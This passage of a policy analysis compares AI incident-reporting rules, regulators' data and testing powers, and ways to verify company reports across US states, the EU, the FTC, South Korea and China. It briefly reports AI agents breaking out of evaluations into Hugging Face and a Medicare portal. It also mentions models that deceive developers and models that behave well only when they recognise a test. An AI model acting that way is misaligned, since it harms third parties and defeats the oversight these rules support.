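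The first serious test of the definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The law's text supports Pho's reading. Nobody has reported an injury or anything like $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have owed a report only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

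The EU's threshold is much lower. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death can qualify. The Code of Practice sets the deadlines for companies that sign it, as Kodama and Chen describe. The table applies the two approaches to five cases.

| Case | Must the developer report it in the three states? | Must a signatory of the Code report it in the EU? |
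|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model's expert-level advice to release a pathogen, and 60 people fall seriously ill | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| An agent in training breaks into a government website and takes data | Probably not | Probably, if the breach is serious |
| A teenager kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to | Probably not | Yes, within 10 days, if the company learns of the death and of its model's role |
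| A chatbot gives dangerous replies in 1% of crisis conversations | No | No, unless a reply leads to serious harm |

### Deadlines, contents and recipients

The deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident but does not define the word. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief.

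Suppose a security team notices odd entries in its logs on June 1, has good reason by June 3 to believe that a reportable incident has occurred, and confirms it on June 20. The report would be due by June 6 in New York and Illinois. In California, it would be due by June 18 if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, and by July 5 if discovery requires confirmation. The longer the investigation takes, the more it matters which event triggers the deadline, compared with the number of days allowed.

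| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Presumably January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
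| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | AI Office |
| Follow-up reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, and a final report within 60 days of that |
| Regular reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same | A model report at release, with updates |
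| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

(Illinois's date is uncertain because the act sets 2028 for safety frameworks and yearly audits but no separate date for incident reports, so the state's default rule for new laws should apply.)

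The EU's shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories have five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The state reports are very short. California's form has to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could answer in a paragraph without naming the version of the model, the safeguards that failed, or the fix. A short form helps in the first three days, when a company knows little and should be dealing with the incident. However, a developer that learns the cause a month later "may" amend its report but does not have to.

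Signatories of the EU Code must keep reporting on an incident until they have resolved it. Their reports must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns found in the company's monitoring after release, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. An authority that received such reports from two companies could notice that their incidents had the same cause, which it could rarely learn from the Californian form.

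A developer may learn of an incident late when it happened in another company's product. The Code therefore requires signatories to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents. The states let members of the public report directly, but California's emergency office can choose whether to review those reports, while it must review the ones from developers.

How well the reports are read depends partly on who receives them. California sends them to a disaster agency, which has experience of emergencies but not of AI models. New York's office sits within a financial regulator, and large developers must pay its running costs, which partly addresses the concern that agencies lack the staff to use what they collect. Illinois also charges the developers it supervises. New York and Illinois both bar large developers from operating there without filing an ownership statement, so each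 office will have a list of companies that should be reporting. California's SB 53 creates no such register or charge, so the disaster agency may not know which developers have failed to report.

From January 2027, a developer with a reportable incident will usually owe New York a report well before it owes one to California. It could send both states the same text, which would make California's 15 days less important in practice. A federal law could reverse this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft would send incident reports to CAISI within 15 days and bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of models. The whole country could then have California's slower deadline. (The FRONTIER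 Act, another federal proposal, would require incident reports within 72 hours.)

### Summaries of internal risk and model reports

Developers file incident reports only when something goes wrong. The three states also require regular reports from large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. Every three months, these developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are the only regular reports in the state laws that cover a model before its release. A model can do damage before then, as when an unreleased agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

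The statutes don't prescribe a method for the assessment or a form for the summary. Each developer writes and must publish its own framework for assessing risk from internal use, and California can fine a developer that breaks its framework. California also allows any other "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. New York requires its office to agree to the change, a small but useful safeguard because a company could otherwise switch to yearly summaries when its models are improving fastest.

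The summaries need not include how much of a company's research its AI does. For example, Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 would belong in a summary only if the company's assessment had treated automation as a source of catastrophic risk. State officials who receive every summary could therefore still have to rely on the company's blog for information about the speed of AI research.

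The model report under the EU Code is much more detailed. Signatories send one to the AI Office when they release a model, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models. It describes how the company trained the model and has used it, including to develop other models. It also gives the results of risk assessments, samples of the model's answers in evaluations, and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. A regulator needs this kind of detail to judge a company's evidence separately from its conclusion, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it thin.

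In the states, the nearest equivalent is the transparency report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but the state gets the same summary as the public. Companies that don't sign the EU Code don't have to file a model report as such.

### Penalties for silence and falsehood

A fine of $1 million is small for the companies these laws cover. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 26 minutes. The EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for the same company. If the company put its chance of being caught at one in ten, its expected fine for hiding an incident from California would be $100,000. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment that reduced New York's penalties,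 which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The federal discussion draft has the same $1 million limit but counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that filed its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Daily counting suits a reporting duty better because a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to report quickly. The state laws don't make clear whether a month's delay is one violation or many.

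All three states require every frontier developer to report, but they can fine only large ones. Under SB 53, a well-funded laboratory with no product, and so no revenue, could train a model above the threshold, have a critical safety incident and ignore the reporting deadline without risking a fine.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition does not cover other subjects, so a company that misstated how often its chatbot fails teenagers in crisis would not violate it, though it might break consumer protection law.

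The risk of exposure may matter more to developers than the financial penalty. California forbids developers to retaliate against employees who handle safety incidents and take evidence of a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. If hundreds of people know about an incident, the company can't count on all of them to keep quiet. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also be public, even though the reports themselves are exempt from public-records laws.

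### How many reports have developers filed?

No official count of reports to California appears to be public, although the law has been in force for eleven months. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor anonymous totals every year, starting January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

California's total may well be zero. That could mean that companies are safe, that they don't look for incidents, that they hide what they find, or that almost nothing meets the definition. The 2026 hacks suggest that the definition would explain much of it. The state could make a zero easier to interpret by also reporting how many developers sent their quarterly summaries and how many reports came from the public, but the statute requires only information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed.

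### Which data the laws collect

None of these duties reveals how often users are harmed. The table compares the seven categories of performance data with what developers must file or publish without being asked.

| Category | The 2023 federal order and 2024 draft rule | The three state laws | The EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scale and inputs | Training runs and large clusters, every quarter | Nothing beyond what developers choose to publish | An outline of training methods and data |
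| Evaluation results | Red-team results | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Results for the severe risks in the Code, with samples |
| Safeguard performance | Measures against theft of the model | A description in the company's framework | A description of measures against severe risks |
| Usage by task, sector and user group | Nothing | Nothing | A general description of how people use the model |
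| Effects on users | Nothing | Nothing | Only serious incidents |
| Incidents and near misses | Nothing specific | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, from a single death upwards |
| AI use inside the laboratory | Nothing | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | An outline of the model's role in developing others |

The federal rule would have required companies to report mostly on how they build models and little on what happened afterwards. The state laws cover what happens afterwards, but only for the worst accidents. Even in Europe, where a single death triggers a report, the AI Office receives a list of events without the total number of conversations, so it cannot calculate how often such events occur. NHTSA has the same problem with its crash reports.

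### Should the duty cover more than catastrophes?

The California Legislature explained its choice in the findings of SB 53. It wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it accepted that smaller developers might need further legislation later. A high threshold also keeps officials from having to search through too many reports. Under a lower one, if one in 10,000 of the 1.5 million people a week who may show signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT came to serious harm, OpenAI alone might owe 150 reports a week, and an official would have to find a report about stolen model weights among them.

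Most state AI laws and bills deal with everyday harms such as bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which contrasts them with the RAISE Act. Insisting on covering everyday harms might also have left California with no reporting duty at all. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he then convened a working group to draft policy principles, and the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before its final amendments.

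These reasons justify leaving everyday harms out of an emergency report, but not leaving out near misses. The legislature wanted early warning of catastrophes, and a law that mostly requires reports after people are hurt provides little of it. An agent breaking out of a test and into another company's systems is the event officials would most want to study before a worse one happens. SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours of certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including thefts of model weights, even if no one had been hurt.

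OpenAI has since moved closer to this view. In August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked for an amendment to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach closely fits that description. As Engadget describes it, the proposal concerns monitoring, so unless the definition of an incident also changes, a developer could detect such a breach and still not have to report it to California.

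The federal discussion draft would remove the requirement that somebody has been harmed, but it would also drop the clause on models that deceive their developers, which is the one trigger in the state laws that can apply before an injury. A legislature could remove the harm requirement and keep the deception clause. The number of reports should stay manageable if reportable near misses are limited to intrusions into other people's systems, thefts of weights and serious failures of control.

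Lowering the threshold further would not give a regulator good data on everyday effects. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in 60 homes over a year. No single incident involves more than 50 people, so the state definition of catastrophic risk doesn't apply. If the state required a report on each death instead, it would receive the cases that relatives or lawyers had brought to the company's attention, but it would need a regular statistical return to tell whether the chatbot was getting safer.

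New York could try to require such a report without a new statute, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve the act's purpose. But that purpose is mainly to manage catastrophic risk, so companies would have a good argument that figures on teenagers in crisis fall outside it. California's government is also considering changes, and on November 18, 2026 it published recommendations that include continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

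A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, requires a modest version of a statistical return. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They don't have to report the number of crisis conversations, so the state won't be able to tell whether an operator that reports 500,000 referrals reached nearly everyone in crisis or only one in ten.

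## Powers to demand data and to test models

An authority that receives only a count of crisis referrals learns little unless it can ask the company for the number of crisis conversations as well. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies that don't answer such questions. The FTC has been able to demand answers from American companies since 1914, although its fine for ignoring a demand is tiny. Both have used these powers on the largest AI companies, but neither appears to have published a rate of harm to users as a result.

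### From a question to a fine in the EU

The AI Office normally begins with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The formal powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act.

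| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | At any time | Nothing, but refusing to talk makes a formal request more likely |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance, or when its scientific panel of independent experts needs it | Supply the documents and answers by the deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models | Give access to the model |
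| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After sending preliminary findings and hearing the company | Pay, or appeal to the EU's courts |

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can ask for documents the Act already requires the company to keep, such as technical documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments. It can also ask for any other information it needs to assess compliance.

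That last condition is the main limit on what the Commission can ask. Suppose the AI Office asked OpenAI how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply to a teenager in crisis. The AI Office could argue that the answer bears on systemic risk, which the Act defines broadly enough to include serious effects on public health. OpenAI could reply that no article sets a limit on that rate, and that the Code of Practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It isn't clear who would win. The AI Office could much more easily justify asking how often OpenAI's agents break into other companies' systems.

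Article 91 lists no grounds on which a company may refuse to answer. A company can argue that the Commission doesn't need the information, or ask for more time. In competition cases, the EU's courts have also let companies withhold correspondence with independent lawyers and decline to admit that they broke the law, and they would probably do the same here. But companies still had to hand over facts and existing documents, even damaging ones. By that standard, a developer could refuse to say whether it had failed to control its agents, but would have to say how many of them left their test environment in July.

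### How deeply the Commission can test a model

Article 92 allows the Commission to access a model through its ordinary API or by deeper technical means, including through its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out the details. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

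Under these rules the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and permission to inspect and change the system's internal state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, and the company may not add restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

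The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests, which keeps the test questions out of the developer's next training run.

The regulation does not mention records of users' conversations as a kind of access, so the Commission would still need a request for information to learn how many real users are in crisis. With the powers to demand data and to test models, the AI Office could check a company's reported failure rate against the Office's own tests.

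The Commission can hire independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer in the past 12 months, though such a contract is not an automatic bar, and the developer can object that an expert isn't independent. These rules may leave few candidates, since the people with the most experience testing frontier models usually gained it by working with the developers. METR, for instance, worked inside Anthropic until October 29, 2026.

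The Commission is also preparing to do some testing itself. It is building secure test environments for the most advanced models and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment, a German retail news site relaying a report by Heise. A power to obtain a model's weights is of limited use to an authority that cannot store them securely, and a leak from the Commission could do more harm than the evaluation prevented.

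### Measures and fines

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. This condition protects companies from orders based on rumour, but evaluations take time. The July regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. If a company offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding instead of pursuing the matter further.

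Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some press reports mention only the 3%, and others give both figures without explaining which applies. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30% of a year's revenue, although the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate.

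The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, answering it falsely, or refusing access to a model, even if the model itself complies with the Act. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each request for information in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

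These rules apply to models, but the AI Office also supervises AI systems that companies build on their own models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A legal overview on Mondaq explains that for these systems the office can inspect the company's premises and interview people there. The office can also send a "simple" request, which the company may ignore but may not answer falsely, or a formal decision that compels an answer. So the office has stronger investigative powers over the product than over the model inside it. But most of the Act's duties for an ordinary chatbot concern transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, so the office may struggle to connect a question about dangerous advice to one of these duties.

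### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq gives August 29, which can't be right because on August 26 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had sent the requests that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that she published the following weekend.

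There were two sets of questions. The set on safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know

- how they protect their models from theft, by people or by AI,
- how much access they give to outside testers,
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

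She said that the Commission had not sent this set to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them.

The other set concerned copyright. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission wrote to those that had not published one or had not responded to its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that this set went to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave the same figure for both sets together. The accounts would be consistent if the copyright questions went to most of the companies and the safety questions to a smaller, largely overlapping group. Mätzler's description supports this, as he writes that providers of the most capable models received additional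 questions.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which left it unclear whether companies had to answer. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company only after that. This is close to the two-stage procedure for AI systems. But Article 91 has no such stages for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. The Commission may have decided to be lenient on the first round, but a company that ignored the letter because it was called "simple" would risk a fine.

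The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Regnier said in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* that the letters were only requests for information and that the Commission was still in dialogue with all the companies. When journalists asked about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, he said only that the Commission was "in close contact" with both, according to an AFP report on Boursorama (2026).

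Virkkunen identified both companies in an interview. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), which carried the interview on October 9, adds that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. She said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A few days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said that the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. The binding requests followed voluntary disclosures by the two companies, which the AI Office had judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

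Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. This is probably because the agents acted during tests, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from *developing* them, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the AI Office anyway. If either company cited the exemption to challenge a request, the EU's courts would have to decide how far it goes. Their decision would also determine whether the AI Office can see how companies use AI inside their own laboratories.

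On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time specifically about the incidents. Virkkunen disclosed this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. The companies had answered its August requests, and it was still analysing their replies. Virkkunen named a formal investigation as a possible next step.

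The specific questions therefore came 74 days after the general ones, and nearly four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, even though companies had been filing incident reports. The reporting rules had not produced even a count of cases, which the AI Office could have asked for in August. It may have wanted the replies to the general questions first, so that it would know what to ask. Or the young office may have had too few people to read more than 30 sets of replies on copyright and safety.

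### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The FTC issued its companion-chatbot orders of September 11, 2025 under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it demand reports and written answers without alleging wrongdoing. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

Besides data on harmful outputs, complaints and testing, the FTC asked how the companies make money from the time people spend with chatbots, and how they design and approve characters, enforce age limits, and use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC chose its questions before it knew what data the companies had, and the companies answer in long written reports that FTC staff have to make comparable.

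The study appears to have led to no public report after almost 15 months, which is not unusually slow. In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to report on their use of personal data, and it published its findings in September 2024. Its study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took only a year. Even a year would be too slow for a regulator trying to catch a failing safeguard, because companies may have released several new models by then.

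The number of recipients is small partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. The requirement doesn't apply when the agency is investigating particular companies. A study of seven or nine companies avoids that step. Only five to ten companies in the United States train frontier models, so the limit would not seriously hinder a study of them.

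Section 6(b) also lets the FTC require annual reports, a power it has rarely used. In the 1970s it required several hundred large manufacturers to report their sales, costs and profits for each line of business every year. Many of them challenged the requirement in court, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. The FTC could in principle use the same section, without a new statute, to make the largest chatbot companies report their failure rate in crisis conversations every year. But later FTC leadership could drop the requirement as easily as it was imposed.

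On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories that could lead to enforcement. In such investigations the agency normally obtains evidence through civil investigative demands, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. If a company promised to send parents alerts and often failed to do so, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. Consumer protection law would be harder to apply to an agent's break-in at another company unless the developer had misled its customers about safety.

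The FTC seldom publishes what it asks in an investigation, so the public may learn nothing from this one until the agency sues, settles or closes the matter.

### How a company can contest an FTC demand

A company that objects to an FTC demand must first discuss it with the agency's staff, who often agree to narrow it or extend the deadline. The company can then petition the FTC's commissioners, who head the agency, to cancel or limit the demand, generally within 20 days of receiving it. The FTC publishes these petitions and the commissioners' rulings, apart from confidential details, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file one.

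If they reject the petition, the company can refuse to comply and argue its case in court. The Supreme Court set a low standard for such demands in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about a report under Section 6(b). The agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Court upheld the agency's request even on the assumption that it came from nothing more than "official curiosity".

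Courts sometimes block the FTC's demands for information. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, because she found that the agency had probably sent it in retaliation for the group's journalism. The FTC appealed. An AI company that had publicly quarrelled with the administration might make the same argument, but it would need evidence of retaliation, which would be difficult to show if the FTC had sent the demand to all its competitors too.

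The fine for ignoring a Section 6(b) order is about $700 a day, or about $255,000 for a full year, and it starts only 30 days after the FTC gives notice that the report is overdue. The main threat is a court order, because defying one is contempt. Lying in the answers is also a crime. These threats make outright refusal unlikely, but a company that only wants to delay can do so cheaply while the courts consider the matter.

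### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT demand materials from an AI company, or send officials to inspect its premises and records, when the ministry discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint about one. Those duties include labelling AI-generated content and managing the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must also send the ministry the results of their risk management, even when it does not suspect a breach.

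The largest fine, which applies for example to a company that disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation, is 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. For a large foreign developer, the inspection is a bigger incentive to comply than the fine.

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, lets the authorities inspect a service. The provider must explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and must supply any technical and data support the inspectors need. Officials must keep business secrets and personal information confidential, but the measures don't require them to suspect a breach, state a purpose or set a deadline. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can order it to suspend its service.

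Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, so the authorities usually see a chatbot before the public does. However, the measures cover only services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They would not cover an agent that a laboratory was still testing, as in the Hugging Face attack.

### Speed, depth and protection from fishing expeditions

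Companies worry about fishing expeditions, in which an authority demands a mass of records in the hope of finding something wrong. The table compares the main powers on this risk and on the speed and depth of access they provide.

| Power | Speed | Depth | Protection against fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models | First requests three weeks after the power took effect; replies still under analysis in November | Documents and answers, then source code, weights and whatever employees can see | Stated purpose; information must be necessary to assess compliance; deeper access needs further grounds |
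| US, Section 6(b) study | 45 days for answers in 2025; one to four years to publish in earlier studies | Written answers and internal figures, but no power to test a model | Weak legal standard; petition to the FTC and then the courts |
| US, FTC investigation | Varies, and mostly out of public view | Documents, answers and testimony | The commissioners must first authorise the subject; the same petition and courts |
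| South Korea | Quick in principle, but the ministry has delayed fines | Materials and inspection of premises | Strongest on paper: a suspected breach or a complaint |
| China | Potentially immediate | Training data, algorithms and technical support | Little beyond the duty of confidentiality |

The Korean condition, which lets the ministry ask for data only when it suspects a breach, protects companies best but would be a poor basis for collecting rates of harm. If one chatbot fails people in crisis far more often than its rival, the ministry may never find out, because nobody outside the two companies has reason to suspect it. A power that requires no suspicion, as in the FTC's studies, is much better for collecting these rates, but it also lets an authority make broad requests, such as for ten years of emails.

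The grounds an authority needs could instead depend on how intrusive its demand is. A request for a monthly total, defined in advance and identical for every large developer, does little damage even if the authority has no suspicion. A request for the weights of an unreleased model could do enormous damage if the authority lost them, so it should need specific reasons and a decision that a court can review quickly. The EU comes closest to this, since it requires more to justify an evaluation than a request for information. Its weakness is that Article 91 covers "any additional information", so the Commission can demand a monthly total and a large archive of internal messages on the same terms. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a standard list of figures it expects to request from all developers and explaining any departure from it.

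Even when a question is small and precise, the answer depends on what the company knows. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. OpenAI, for instance, did not record the Medicare breach until nearly eight weeks after it happened. If the AI Office had asked in July how many such incidents there had been, OpenAI could have given an honest answer that was too low. To fine OpenAI for misleading information, the Commission would have had to show that the company was at least negligent in not knowing.

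## How reported data is checked

A company can report a false figure because it is lying or because it doesn't know the true one, and penalties for lying don't fix honest errors. A regulator can also hear from employee whistleblowers, rerun the company's evaluations, or send auditors to read the raw records.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements | Nothing alone, but they make lying more expensive if something else exposes the lie | Honest mistakes, and lies that nobody checks |
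| Whistleblowers | Results a company has hidden, and definitions it chose in order to mislead | Anything that no employee has noticed, and most rates |
| Rerunning evaluations | Test scores that are too high or that the company picked from several runs | How the product treats real users, and what happens inside the company |
| Auditors with raw records | Wrong calculations, lenient grading and missing cases | Events that the company never recorded, and records it has deleted |

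### Penalties and whistleblowers

Suppose a company would lose $20 million in sales if it reported its true failure rate. A $1 million fine would not deter it from lying, even if it were certain to be caught. A $100 million fine would deter it only if it thought its chance of being caught was above one in five. The size of the fine therefore matters less than whether anyone can check the figure.

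Laws against false statements also usually excuse good-faith mistakes. If a company assumed the wrong specificity for its classifier and reported six times as many crisis conversations as there were, it would probably not have broken such a law, but the regulator would still have the wrong number.

Employees can know things that published figures don't show, such as that a team ran a test five times and reported the one run that passed. Speaking up can be financially risky. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks that worried him and other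 AI employees were not illegal. A legal duty to report accurate data would partly fix this, because an employee who exposed a false figure would be reporting a breach of the law.

Whistleblowers can only report problems they know about, and OpenAI's staff may not have known of the Medicare breach until the company reviewed its old runs. Also, an employee's account remains an allegation until someone checks it against the company's records.

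### Rerunning evaluations

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot answered 98% of 1,000 test conversations acceptably, and a regulator repeats the test on 1,000 new conversations of the same kind. A result of 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, would be good evidence that the company's figure was too high, but a result of 97.5% could easily differ by chance. The regulator needs the same version of the model, the same settings and the same grading guide, or it won't know whether a difference comes from misreporting by the company or from how the regulator ran the test.

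A rerun of a developer's test is only as independent as the body that carries it out. The US government's testing center, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISSI's staff now answer informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Political pressure would probably affect which models the center tests and which results it publishes more than the scores themselves, because another laboratory could check a score by repeating the test.

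Even an honest, independent rerun covers only the model's responses to a tester's prompts, which leaves several gaps. The tester doesn't know how often real users ask the same thing. The company may submit one version of a model and later serve another, or change the product around it. Finding rare failures also takes very large samples. A tester can send a chatbot 30,000 short messages, but running 30,000 trials of an agent is impractical when each trial takes days.

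A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can produce the same output as one that always behaves well. Testers have a better chance of telling the two apart if they have records of the model's reasoning, or the access to its internal state that the EU's rules allow. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, and that "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

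Finally, testers can't learn from a model's outputs how the company behaves. For example, the outputs wouldn't show that the company's staff had warned against releasing the model.

### Reading the raw records

An auditor with the raw records can recalculate a figure from the start. Suppose a company's graders read 1,000 crisis conversations, marked ten as failures and reported a rate of 1%. The auditor has its own clinicians regrade 300 of the 990 conversations that passed, and they find six more failures. That suggests the company's graders missed about 20 failures among the 990, which, added to the original ten, gives a true rate of about 3%. Even allowing for the small sample, the rate is probably at least 1.9%, so the company's graders were too lenient.

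The auditor must also check that the file is complete by comparing it with a count from another source, such as billing or server records. If the server records show 10 million conversations in a week and the file contains 9.6 million, the company has to explain the missing 400,000.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records of events as they happen. For example, if a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who visits every six months can examine only the most recent 30 days. A law that gives auditors access also needs to set how long companies must keep their logs.

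### The Hugging Face investigation

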